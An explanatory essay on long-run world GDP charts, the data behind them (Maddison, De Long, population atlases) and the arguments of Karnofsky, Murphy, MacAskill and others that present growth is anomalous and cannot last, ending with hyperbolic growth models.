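# Long-run world GDP charts and the argument that our era is anomalous

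## What the long-run charts show and where their numbers come from

Gross world product (GWP), also called world GDP, is the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Figures for recent decades come from government statistics, and economists have reconstructed those for earlier centuries. Charts that combine the two go back to year 1 or, in one case, to a million years BC. On a linear axis, the line is almost flat for most of its length and then rises almost vertically, which is why it is nicknamed the hockey stick. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI and philanthropy, and others argue from this shape that present growth is abnormal and cannot last long. They add that growth has sped up before and that advanced AI could speed it up again.

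### Reading the curve

A growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year. The doubling time, the number of years output takes to double, is roughly 70 divided by the growth rate, so at 2% a year output doubles in about 35 years. Output is usually measured in international dollars, a hypothetical currency that corrects for inflation and for price differences between countries. Each series uses the prices of one base year (1990, 2011 and 2021 are all in use), so comparisons across series should use ratios and growth rates rather than dollar levels.

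Human Progress, a data site of the Cato Institute, puts gross world product (GWP), in 2011 international dollars, at $430 billion in 1500, $1.2 trillion in 1820, $3.4 trillion in 1900 and $121 trillion in 2018. Its *Global Income Is Rising* cites the economist Angus Maddison's estimate that income per person was about $800 in both year 1 and year 1000. Multiplying that by the economist Michael Kremer's world population figures of 170 million and 265 million gives a GWP of roughly $140 billion in year 1 and $210 billion in year 1000. On a linear chart 20 centimetres tall, with the 2018 figure at the top, the line would be less than a millimetre above the axis in 1500, 2 millimetres in 1820 and under 6 in 1900.

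The shape alone proves little, though, because exponential growth, meaning growth at a constant percentage rate, always looks like a hockey stick on a linear axis if the chart runs long enough. Something that grows at exactly 2% a year for 350 years doubles ten times and ends about a thousand times larger. The last 35 years fill half the height of the chart, while the first 175 lie in the bottom 3%. The growth rate is the same on both sides of the bend, and extending the chart by a century would move the bend a century to the right.

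A logarithmic axis removes the illusion because equal vertical distances on it stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line, and an upward curve means the growth rate has risen. World output curves upward on this axis. In Human Progress's figures, it grew about 0.3% a year from 1500 to 1820, 1.3% from 1820 to 1900 and slightly more than 3% after that, so its doubling time fell from about 230 years to about 54 and then to 23.

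Our World in Data, a publisher of long-run statistics, has issued its chart of GDP per person both as *History's hockey stick* (2019) and on a ratio scale. In the site's older entry on economic growth, its founder, Max Roser, describes economic history as having "only two parts", a very long age of poverty without lasting growth and a short one with it. He treats the onset of growth as the one important event. That account fits income per person better than it fits total output, which is income per person multiplied by population. Toby Newberry, who surveyed the datasets in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, found one turning point in income per person, around 1800, but two in population, at the start of farming and at the industrial revolution.

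Roser's view of the future draws on a history of technology that begins with the first stone tools. In *Technology over the long run*, which Freethink reprinted, he sees in this history "how unusual our time is", and he expects to see technologies in his lifetime that he cannot now imagine. His article *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world* uses the idea of transformative AI, defined by the size of its effect on the world, to help readers picture a very different future. Roser uses the past more loosely than Karnofsky does, because his argument that large change is possible does not depend on a particular growth curve.

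### Three sources in one line

Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2026, updated in July) covers the years 1 to 2025 by joining three sources. From 1990 onwards, the figures are the World Bank's. For 1820 to 1990, the site works backwards from the World Bank's 1990 value using growth rates from the Maddison Project Database, in which researchers at Groningen continue Maddison's work. For years before 1820, it uses growth rates from the last database Maddison himself released, in 2010. Because each earlier level is calculated from a later one, an error in the 1990 value or in any of the growth rates shifts all the levels before it.

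The long flat part of the chart is based on few data points. Our World in Data lists values for 51 years, and 36 of those years fall between 1990 and 2025. Only six come before 1850: the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820. The line from year 1 to year 1000 connects just two points, so it shows no dip when the western Roman empire collapsed.

In the OECD's *The World Economy*, Maddison explains that he first made a rough world estimate back to 1500 as background to his detailed work on the period after 1820, mainly to emphasise how dramatically growth had accelerated. He later extended the figures back to 1000 and then to year 1 for many countries. Gregory Clark, an economic historian at the University of California, Davis, calls the numbers before 1820 "fictions" in his review of Maddison's *Contours of the World Economy*.

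The growth Maddison shows before 1820 depends on his assumption that any society at subsistence had an income of $400 a year per person (in 1990 international dollars). Of his 27 figures for income per person in the year 1000, 26 lie between $400 and $450. By 1820, when better evidence begins, nearly every society is well above $400, so the series has to show growth in between. Clark notes that if Maddison had chosen $700, the series would show no growth in income from year 1 to 1820. And $400 looks too low. It buys about 0.75 kilograms of wheat bread a day, or 1,500 kilocalories, whereas anthropologists have recorded a median of 2,340 among surviving hunter-gatherers and shifting cultivators. Maddison's growth rates for the intervening centuries are equally unreliable, since Austria, Denmark, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland all grow at exactly 0.170% a year per person from 1500 to 1820.

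Later researchers have used more evidence, but little exists. *Asterisk* magazine's *GDP: We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* traces the Maddison Project's newer figures for year 1 to a 2009 paper by Walter Scheidel and Steven Friesen on the Roman economy. They had only one wheat price for Roman Egypt in the century they studied. They estimated consumption at the equivalent of 680 kilograms of wheat per person per year. That comes to about $700 if subsistence is 390 kilograms and is worth $400, so the newer figure still depends on the assumed $400.

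### De Long's million years

The longest series comes from *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998) by J. Bradford De Long, an economist at Berkeley. He multiplied Kremer's population series by estimates of income per person. For 1820 onwards he used Maddison's incomes, and for earlier years he inferred income from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each additional percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person (in 1990 international dollars), a close fit with an adjusted R² of 0.84. De Long applied this relation to the earlier years, so his income figure for the year 900, for example, is based on how fast population was growing then.

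The justification is that in a Malthusian economy, extra output feeds extra people and income per person stays near subsistence. Population growth therefore indicates how far income is above that level. For most of the past, the growth rate barely changed. De Long's table gives an income of about $340 a person where population hardly grows. Growth of 0.1% a year, which Newberry gives as typical for farming societies, adds only about $117.

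De Long then made a second adjustment. Maddison's method values past output at recent prices and does not account for goods that people in the past could not buy at any price. De Long estimated that about three-quarters of present spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, so he "somewhat arbitrarily" credited the period since then with a further fourfold rise in income per person. He also published a series without this adjustment, which he called "ex-Nordhaus" after the economist William Nordhaus. The table shows both series in billions of 1990 international dollars.

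| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person, no allowance | GWP, no allowance | GWP, with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | $344 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 170 | $404 | 69 | 18.5 |
| 1000 | 265 | $494 | 131 | 35 |
| 1500 | 425 | $512 | 218 | 59 |
| 1800 | 900 | $722 | 650 | 175 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | $1,263 | 2,052 | 1,103 |
| 2000 | 6,272 | $6,103 | 38,282 | 41,017 |

Output rises about 2,200-fold from year 1 to 2000 with the allowance, which depends on a judgment about how much variety is worth, and about 560-fold without it. The whole difference arises after 1800. Growth from year 1 to 1000 is about 0.07% a year in both series, but growth from 1900 to 2000 is 3.7% a year with the allowance, which De Long prefers to include, and 3.0% without it.

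The early figures in the table also contain little independent information about the economy. Between 10,000 BC and 1500, output rises about 160-fold. Population grows by a factor of 106 and income per person by a factor of 1.5, but De Long inferred the income figures from population. He also published a third version that holds income constant before 1500, and its total for year 1 differs from his preferred one by about 5%. Early GWP is therefore roughly a population estimate multiplied by an assumed subsistence income. In Equitable Growth's 2014 reprint of the paper, De Long added that, lacking data, "we can make data up out of thin air" by reasoning from slow population growth. That reasoning has some merit. People with ample food can double their numbers every generation, or grow about 2.5% a year, yet world population grew by only about 0.07% a year from 5000 BC to 1345, so most people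 must have been short of food or something else they needed.

### Was everyone poor before 1800?

Clark, who called Maddison's numbers fictions, also gives the strongest defence of a flat line. He objects that Maddison found too much growth before 1800. In his book *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), he argues that the average person in 1800 lived no better than the average person of 100,000 BC. A better plough or a new crop raised income for a while, but then fewer people died, and the population grew until income was back where it started. Technology improved slowly over those millennia, and the result was a larger population.

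Clark's main evidence is the wages of English labourers. According to his review, a farm labourer's daily wage bought the equivalent of 7 kilograms of bread in 1209 and 9 in the 1440s, and rural and urban real wages showed no gain between 1550 and 1800. Skeletons also suggest little long-run improvement. The median male height in a range of societies from the year 1000 and earlier was 166 centimetres, against 168 for Englishmen around 1820. De Long's reprint puts pre-industrial men at about 160 centimetres and concludes that they were very poor. Both sources find no steady trend in heights between the invention of farming and the industrial age, though they disagree about how poor people were.

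Many historians think Clark treats a tendency as a law. In *The Malthus delusion* (2008), Karl Gunnar Persson, an economic historian at Copenhagen, objects that people in western Europe married later when prospects were bad, and that no known society has reproduced at the biological maximum. Clark's own tests on English data found no significant response of births or deaths to income. Land cannot have been scarce everywhere and always, since the world held only some 8 million people around the time farming began. Wages are also a poor guide to total income, because they move with workers' bargaining power. After the Black Death, wages rose because labour was scarce, regardless of what happened to output per person.

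Persson also has estimates that point above subsistence. Even the most conservative figure for the Roman empire is more than twice the $400 level, and England in 1688 stood at about 3.5 times that level. Towns give a cross-check, since farmers have to feed them. Suppose the urban share of a population rises from 5% to 20% while townspeople's incomes go from twice to four times those of country people. By Persson's calculation output per farm worker must then have more than tripled, or a little more than doubled if the country imported a tenth of its food. (Clark would answer that urban shares mislead. Wills show that 40% of English men already worked outside farming and other primary industries in 1570, when only 3.5% of the population lived in towns.)

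Persson's most interesting point comes from a model he built with Peter Skott. It keeps both Malthusian assumptions, that births increase when income rises and that output per head falls as land fills up, but lets technology improve at a steady pace. Income then settles permanently above subsistence, and population grows just fast enough for crowding to cancel each year's technical gain. Faster progress raises the level at which income settles. Clark's account is the special case in which progress keeps stopping.

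Much of this dispute matters less for the charts than its intensity suggests. If Persson is right, incomes in some regions were two to four times Maddison's floor, and the flat part of the income chart should show rises and falls. Total output over the same centuries would still follow population, because on either account income per person did not multiply as it has since 1800.

### What the price of light leaves out

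De Long's fourfold allowance was a guess at the size of a real problem, part of which Nordhaus had measured. To compare output across years, statisticians divide spending by a price index. When a new product replaces an old one, they usually splice the new price onto the old series. If the new product does the job far better at the time of the switch, the index leaves out that gain.

Nordhaus, in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, chose lighting because people have always wanted it and it comes in physical units. He measured lamps, including an antique Roman one filled with sesame oil, which gave 17.5 lumen-hours (a unit of light delivered) per 1,000 British thermal units of fuel, according to Asterisk. A tallow candle of 1800 gave about 22, and a fluorescent bulb of 1992 gave 20,011. The change is even larger when measured in working time. An average worker had to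 work 5.4 hours to buy 1,000 lumen-hours in 1800 and 0.00012 hours in 1992, a 45,000-fold fall. Nordhaus estimates that conventional price indexes have understated the growth of lighting output by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since about 1800. Fouquet and Pearson, in *Seven centuries of energy services*, found a change of similar scale in the United Kingdom, where light cost less than one three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800, while GDP per person had risen 15-fold.

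Lighting is an extreme case, and goods such as bread have improved far less, so Nordhaus tried different guesses about how many goods resemble lighting. By standard figures, American real wages rose about 1,360% between 1800 and 1992. They rose 4,000% in his cautious scenario and 19,000% in his bold one. This range is too wide for anyone to rely on the exact steepness of the modern curve. Newberry is sceptical of the whole correction and prefers De Long's series without it, partly because people get used to abundance and may be no better off for it.

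Nordhaus's lamp measurements are also evidence in their own right, because they don't depend on population estimates or an assumed subsistence income. Lighting efficiency rose by about a quarter between the Roman lamp and the candle of 1800, and then about 900-fold in less than two centuries. Lighting is only one good, and Nordhaus tested only one Roman lamp, but its efficiency can be measured directly and shows the same sharp upturn as the long-run GDP charts.

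### Counting people without censuses

Early GWP estimates depend mostly on population figures, and for the most part nobody counted the people. Kremer's population series, which De Long used, relies on the *Atlas of World Population History*, a 1978 paperback by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, supplemented by United Nations figures after 1920 and by figures from a 1960 magazine article by Edward Deevey for the time before 10,000 BC. Newberry notes that McEvedy and Jones based their own estimates for that earliest period partly on the density of present-day gorilla populations.

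Published estimates of world population agree rather well, but De Long warned in 1998 that this agreement does not make them correct. Newberry explains that authors mostly adjust earlier estimates, which adjusted still earlier ones, so few if any of the series are independent. McEvedy and Jones went further and checked their totals against the consensus. They defended their figure for year 1 on the ground that it fits better on the exponentially rising curve that, they wrote, everyone agrees describes population growth. This is a problem in a debate about the shape of the curve, because their defense assumes that shape.

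The fullest critique is by Timothy Guinnane, an economic historian at Yale, who went through the atlas country by country in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (working paper 2021, journal article 2023). McEvedy and Jones give populations for Burma back to 400 BC, though the record they cite begins with a count of houses in 1783. They give Afghanistan exactly half of Iran's population in every year before 1900. In their figures, the populations of 35% of countries grow by exactly 100% between year 1 and 1000, which suggests that they often picked a round growth rate and filled in the population afterwards. They also judged how many people a place held from the kind of economy they thought it had, so using those populations to measure the economy is circular.

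The atlas does poorly where there are good records to check it against. Historians who reconstructed England's population from counts of births and deaths found that it shrank by 0.07% a year between 1650 and 1700. McEvedy and Jones estimate that it grew by 0.26% a year. Maddison also relied heavily on the atlas. Guinnane finds that Maddison changed only 23% of its figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500.

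Guinnane mostly criticizes studies that compare countries. Some errors in country figures will cancel in a world total, but the bias from choosing figures to fit an expected curve will not.

### How much error the chart can absorb

HYDE, a database of past population and land use that draws on McEvedy and Jones, gives rough margins of error for its world population totals. Newberry quotes them as 1% for 2000, 5% for 1900, 10% for 1800, 25% for 1700, 75% for year 1 and 95% for 10,000 BC. The margins are partly a matter of judgment, but they are good enough for a stress test.

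In De Long's series without the new-goods allowance, output grew by about 0.12% a year from year 1 to 1800. If his figure for 1800 is right but the population in year 1 was 75% higher than he assumed and people were twice as rich, growth was about 0.06%. If there were only a quarter as many people in year 1 as he assumed, at the income he assumed, growth was about 0.2%. In the twentieth century the rate was about 3%, based on figures that rest increasingly on censuses and national accounts. No plausible error in the estimates for year 1 would close that gap. The contrast between modern growth and the average of the previous eighteen centuries is firm, and so is the acceleration after 1820, though its exact size depends on how one values new goods.

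Before 1800, however, the same margins leave room for steady slow growth, a gradual acceleration, or long plateaus with a few jumps, and those possibilities have very different implications for what might come next. Kremer's model of growth depends on early population growth having risen with population, and Ben Garfinkel later tested how far the early data support that. McEvedy and Jones had a curve in mind when they chose their numbers for these centuries, so any curve fitted to those numbers partly reflects theirs.

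## The argument that today's growth cannot last and so our era is unusual

The contrast between growth in the last two centuries and in all earlier ones is the firmest part of the long-run record, and Karnofsky's argument in *This Can't Go On* (2021) relies on little else from history. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, when he wrote the essay, and now works at the AI company Anthropic. The essay is part of a series arguing that this could be the most important century of all time. In an interview that year, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he said that Open Philanthropy was already basing large decisions about money and talent on that idea, although nobody had set out the whole case in one place.

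The argument has two premises. World output has grown by a few percent a year for only a couple of centuries, out of thousands of years of civilisation, and it cannot keep growing at that rate for even another 10,000 years. Growth at this rate must therefore end, and Karnofsky describes three ways it could. Growth could slow to a stop (stagnation), speed up until it runs into physical limits (explosion), or end in a catastrophe from which the economy never recovers (collapse). He complains that almost all news and analysis assumes none of these.

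### Counting atoms

Karnofsky supports the premise about the future with a calculation. He assumes growth of 2% a year, roughly the rate in the richest economies, which cannot grow by copying technology from richer ones. World output has grown faster than that, so the assumption is cautious. After 8,200 years at 2%, the economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size.

He then estimates how many atoms would be available. He takes the highest figure he found for the mass of the Milky Way, 4.5 trillion times the mass of the Sun, and treats all of it as hydrogen, the lightest atom, which gives at most about 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms. Nobody could bring in matter from outside the galaxy, because even light would not cross it in 8,200 years. Each atom would therefore have to support about six economies the size of today's world economy. Karnofsky adapted the argument from the economist Robin Hanson.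 In Overcoming Bias' *Limits To Growth* (2009), Hanson assumed a doubling every 15 years and found that the economy would grow 10²⁰⁰-fold in 10,000 years.

The choice of ceiling hardly matters, because exponential growth soon reaches even a much higher one. The table shows how long it would take, at each growth rate, to reach one present-day world economy per atom in the galaxy, and how much longer it would take to reach a ceiling a million times higher.

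| Growth per year | Years to reach the ceiling | Extra years if the ceiling is a million times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16,100 | 1,390 |
| 2% | 8,100 | 700 |
| 3% | 5,400 | 470 |
| 100% | 230 | 20 |

A lower ceiling also makes little difference. Hanson puts the number of atoms in the solar system at about 10⁵⁷, and 2% annual growth would take about 6,600 years to produce the equivalent of today's world economy for each atom.

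### Murphy's energy limits

Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, made a parallel calculation for energy in "Galactic-Scale Energy" (2011), on his blog Do the Math. American energy use has grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650. Murphy lowers this to 2.3% for convenience, so that use rises tenfold every century, and starts from world consumption of 12 terawatts. At that rate, people would need all the power that 20%-efficient solar panels covering all land could produce after 275 years, and the entire output of the Sun after about 1,400. The galaxy has some 100 billion stars, so using all of its energy would take eleven more tenfold rises, or about 2,500 years in total.

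Heat would cause trouble much sooner for anyone still on Earth. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. After 400 years of 2.3% growth, human energy use would equal the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If the energy came from fusion or some other source besides sunlight, the planet would have to radiate twice as much as it does now. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so doubling it would require an absolute temperature about 19% higher. The average surface temperature would rise from roughly 15°C to 70°C.

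Murphy admits that his premise is easy to challenge. Energy use may level off when population does, and in a later update on Do the Math he discussed a reader's point that American energy use had already departed from its exponential trend. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), the philosopher William MacAskill notes that the American economy grew by about 50% over twenty years without using more energy.

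### Can value grow without matter or energy?

Neither calculation limits GDP directly, because GDP measures what people pay for things, and prices need not depend on how much matter or energy those things contain. The economist Bryan Caplan made this point to Hanson on Econlib (2009): "Economics is about value, not matter." He suggested that with good enough virtual reality, everyone could preside over a simulated utopia and growth could continue forever. Commenters replied that simulations need computers, and computers need matter and energy. Even if a civilisation spread at the speed of light, the matter it could reach would grow only with the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually overtakes that. This rebuts Caplan's example but not his general point, since people might come to value the same amount of computation more and more.

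Murphy's answer in Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011) starts with efficiency. About two-thirds of American energy goes through heat engines, such as power stations and car engines, which turn between 15% and 40% of it into useful work. Thermodynamics limits the efficiency of an engine running between 1,500 kelvin and room temperature to 80%, so he expects overall efficiency to double at most. After that, growth has to come from activities that need hardly any energy. In his toy model, the economy grows by 5% a year while energy use levels off, and such activities make up 98% of the economy by the end of this century. Food and manufactured goods would cost almost nothing relative to incomes, and Murphy finds it bizarre that a vital resource at its physical limit could be so cheap.

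The economist Noah Smith replied on his blog Noahpinion that air is also vital, yet arbitrarily cheap. The comparison is somewhat weak, since nobody is close to using up the air. But Murphy's example of an unworkable economy is one in which food production has shrunk to 1% of the total, and farms already account for only about 1% of American output. Murphy concedes that physics implies an end to economic growth less directly than it implies an end to growth in energy use.

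Karnofsky's answer is better because he grants the principle. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, he imagines an experience with a market value of 10⁸⁵ dollars, about 10⁷¹ times what the world now produces in a year. If one person had it, the economy would be past the limit. But someone who cared only about expected value, and who valued their own life at no more than a year of world output, would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of having this experience. Those odds are so small that if there were a person for every atom in the galaxy and all of them took the gamble, they would probably all lose.

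He also supposes that the best second of a person's life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and imagines one person for every atom in the galaxy, each living a full year of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, the world economy would reach this total in about 9,000 years. After another 1,200 years, each person's year would have to be some 20 billion times better still.

These examples assume that an economy 10⁷⁰ times as large is 10⁷⁰ times as valuable. Karnofsky states this assumption openly, but it may not hold for measured GDP. Nordhaus's work on lighting showed how far price indexes can drift in only two centuries, and statisticians could in principle record 2% growth for millennia without anyone thinking that the final year's output was worth 10⁷⁰ times the first year's. MacAskill has a similar worry about comparing wealth across long periods, and points out that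 someone who wanted dodo meat above all else would consider some people in the past far richer than us.

Karnofsky says he never meant to prove 2% growth impossible over such a period. He asks what reason anyone has to expect it, apart from a trend only a couple of hundred years old. This point is stronger than the atom count because it does not depend on how many economies an atom can support, but it gives no date for the end of growth.

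### Is every view of the future "wild"?

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021), Karnofsky thinks there is a good chance of a productivity explosion by 2100, after which humans, their digital descendants or their machines could spread through the galaxy. People alive now would then be among the first of a vast number, living at the start of the short period in which a nearly lifeless galaxy fills up. He also addresses the suspicion, which he shared for years, that anyone who claims to live at a special time is probably deluded.

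He then considers a "conservative" view on which the same expansion happens but takes 100,000 years, about ten times as long as civilisation has existed. On a chart 1,000 pixels wide that covers the 13.8 billion years since the universe began, each pixel stands for about 14 million years, so the delay would be too short to see. On this view too, people alive now come just before the galaxy fills up.

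On the "skeptical" view, the expansion never happens. Settling other stars may be impossible, people may not want to, humanity may destroy itself first, or another species might get in the way. Karnofsky gives these and other possibilities a combined probability of more than 50%, but he would find it "very weird" to call them overwhelmingly likely, given that humans have only just begun to build computers and spacecraft. In the interview he added that if growth only slows from here, we live near the end of the fastest growth there will ever be.

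The sceptic's position is less strange than this makes it sound. Karnofsky calls his own view and the conservative one wild because they put us at an extraordinary moment, but his main charge against the sceptic is overconfidence. Someone who thinks it 70% likely that humanity never spreads through the galaxy is not overconfident, and is not obviously far from Karnofsky's own estimate. If humanity never spreads that far, our century is still a time of unusually fast growth, but not the beginning of a galactic civilisation.

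The absence of visible aliens does not settle the matter either. Karnofsky thinks the best current analysis favours the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare, which would mean our species has already taken the hardest steps. But a galaxy where civilisations arise and never expand could look just as empty. He accepts that finding intelligent life elsewhere would move him towards the sceptic's view, because whatever had stopped the others would probably stop us too.

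### The odds against a special time

To turn the suspicion into a calculation, MacAskill starts from the philosopher Derek Parfit's remark that we live during "the hinge of history". He defines how influential a time is by how much expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it. He compares spending with investing because money invested at a real return of 5% grows 17,000-fold in 200 years, so people who care most about the distant future need a special reason to spend it now.

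MacAskill tests the claim that we are among the most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. He argues that before looking at any evidence, we should regard ourselves as a random draw from all those people. If a trillion trillion are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 10¹⁸, about as likely as dealing three royal flushes in a row. With only 100 trillion to come, it is 1 in 100 million. Raising that to 1 in 10 would take evidence about 10 million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. For a clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance, that factor is about 3. MacAskill thinks an error in our reasoning is the more likely explanation, just as someone who deals a pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it.

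Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that this definition assumes humanity will survive to have a vast future, whereas Parfit and others call our time decisive because survival is in doubt. To account for that doubt, let N be the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or still to come. The right prior is E(1/N), the average of 1/N over all possible futures, rather than 1/E(N), which is 1 divided by the average of N. The second figure can be far smaller, because a few enormous futures dominate the average of N while short futures dominate the average of 1/N. If there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, that possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, which is 13 orders of magnitude more than 1 in 10¹⁸.

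One in 77,000 is still small, and raising it to 1 in 10 would take evidence with a Bayes factor of about 8,600. But if there is a 10% chance that this century is the last, then before any other evidence there is at least a 10% chance that it is the most influential century from now on. MacAskill's prior is therefore a weak argument against people who think extinction is a serious possibility. It remains a problem for anyone who is confident both that the future will be astronomically large and that we in particular will decide how it goes.

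MacAskill also argues from the historical trend that people after us should be able to do more good than we can, because knowledge keeps growing. An educated European in 1600, for example, believed that witches could summon storms and knew of few ways to affect the distant future, and so would have done better to pass money on to us. Mogensen replies that a donor today has to compare spending with investing, and that if the value of both has risen equally over time, the trend gives no reason to wait. He also finds the line between spending and investing unclear, since MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment but seems to count changing a society's lasting values as direct spending.

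### What the arithmetic supports

The atom count bears mainly on the claim that this is one of the fastest-growing centuries, rather than on the separate claims that it is the most influential century or that growth will explode in it. If 2% growth can last at most another 8,200 years, there can be only about 82 more centuries like this one, and Karnofsky concludes that ours is probably among the 80 or so fastest-growing of all time. Repeated collapses and recoveries could allow more such centuries, because each collapse would make room for new growth. The Earth should stay habitable for about ten million more centuries, so being among the fastest 80 would be remarkable.

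Fast growth gives weaker support to the claim that our time is unusually influential. MacAskill does the same calculation for 10,000 years and calls rapid progress the strongest argument for the claim, since a civilisation that invents things quickly is more likely to discover a decisive technology. He reasons that if there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually high growth, there is at least a 10% chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. But this gives no reason to favour our century over the others in that period, and 10% spread evenly over a hundred centuries is 0.1% for each.

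The arithmetic does not show that growth will explode this century, or even that it will end soon. Growth could continue at 2% for another 5,000 years without reaching the ceiling of one world economy per atom. It could also slow very gradually. If the growth rate halved every 500 years, it would fall from 2% to about 1.7% over the next century, and the economy would eventually level off at about 1.6 million times its present size, far below the ceiling.

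Some readers objected that a limit a few thousand years away doesn't matter now. Karnofsky replies in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that he tries to see history as an observer billions of years old would, and that far more people may live in the distant future than are alive now. These reasons for caring about a distant limit don't show that it is near. Murphy argues in *Limits to economic growth* (2022) that physical limits may soon end economic expansion, but that would mean stagnation or collapse rather than explosive growth. To argue that growth could explode, Karnofsky relies on David Roodman's projection of past growth and on his own essay "The Duplicator", about technology that could copy human minds.

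## What curves fitted to the past can and cannot predict

The projection that Karnofsky cites comes from an equation in which the growth rate depends on how large the economy already is:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is world output or world population, s is a constant, and B sets how strongly the percentage growth rate depends on y. If B is 0, the rate doesn't depend on y and growth is exponential. If B is above 0, growth is hyperbolic, so the rate rises as y rises and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

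The curve reaches infinity at a finite date because the doublings keep getting shorter. Each time y doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^B, so the next doubling takes 1/2^B as long. With B = 1, a first doubling of 100 years is followed by doublings of 50, 25 and 12.5 years, and the infinite series adds up to 200 years. With B = 0.55, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last, and y reaches infinity after about 3.2 times the length of the first doubling. With B = 0.1, y still reaches infinity, but it takes about 15 times the length of the first doubling.

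The equation also gives a quick way to check a forecast. On a hyperbolic curve, the growth rate at any moment is 1 divided by the product of B and the number of years left before the curve goes to infinity. With B = 1, growth is 2% a year when 50 years remain and 10% when 10 remain.

### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, applied this equation to population. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. The three authors, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, argued that people differ from flies because they communicate and can join forces against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and the best fit was:

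population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a B of almost exactly 1. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7%. The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026, but its margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so the data were too imprecise to identify a day. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Newsweek that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the choice of date was a joke (Gibbs, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, 2026).

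The predicted day passed with a little over 8 billion people alive. The formula gives 27 billion for the start of 2020. It had worked well for decades, though. In 1987 Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the projections began to go wrong only around 1993, halfway between the paper's publication and the date it predicted.

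The growth rate had peaked long before that, at 2.1% a year in 1968, and has since fallen by half, as Roodman noted in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). By 1993 the formula implied a rate of 2.9%, faster than world population has ever grown. Because population was above the curve in the 1960s, it stayed close to the curve for about 25 years even as its growth rate fell and the curve's rose. The close match in total population was therefore poor evidence that the process behind the curve was still at work.

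Javier Birchenall reviewed the formula's successes and its failure in *Science* in 2026. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) objects that Birchenall takes the doomsday date too seriously. Rocha, who discussed the equation paper with von Foerster, says he wanted to show that the trend could not last and that people should act before resources ran out. The paper does call for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold families to just over two children. Birth rates fell without one, as richer societies shifted to smaller families. Whatever von Foerster believed, the episode shows that a curve can fit two thousand years of data closely and still fail within a few decades.

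### Hanson's growth modes

On a hyperbolic curve, the farming and industrial revolutions are small variations in one long acceleration. Hanson took the step-change view that growth rose in a few separate shifts. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised in 2000), he started from De Long's million-year series, replaced its oldest population figures, and fitted a sum of exponential terms. In such a sum, a term that starts tiny but grows fast has no visible effect for a very long time, then quickly outgrows the other terms.

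Four such terms matched the data with an average error of 1.8%. The best hyperbolic curve had an error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. One of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, seemed only to smooth the shift into the industrial age, so Hanson tried a version with three terms and an adjustable transition between each pair. He preferred this version, which fitted slightly better.

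| Mode | Doubling time | Largest part of the economy from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The world economy doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If the next mode of growth speeds up doubling by a similar factor, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate.

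The precision comes from the version Hanson chose. The four-term sum, which fits almost as well, gives anything from under three weeks to four years. Either way, the forecast extrapolates from two economic transitions, plus a third comparison with the growth of animal brains over the past 550 million years. His dates for the next transition are even less precise. His preferred version puts it anywhere from 1976 to 2120, depending on what he assumes the growth modes have in common.

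Another problem is that the industrial mode's full growth rate has not yet been observed. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of almost 12% a year, but world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. Hanson explained the slower growth he observed by saying that the economy was still in a long, slow transition. That was reasonable in 2000, but it means that his forecast multiplies a growth rate by a factor when both are inferred from the same curve.

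Even if growth has risen in separate steps rather than hyperbolically, it might still surge in the future. If it has already jumped more than a hundredfold twice, it might do so again, and the timing would be harder to predict than under hyperbolic growth.

### Roodman's random shocks

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) adds chance to the hyperbolic equation. In Roodman's model, output grows at the rate s × y^B, loses a little each year to decay, and receives a random shock at every moment. A shock such as a plague that shrinks the economy in one century also lowers its growth rate in the next, so two worlds that start alike can take off thousands of years apart. Roodman borrowed the mathematics from finance, where economists use it to price options.

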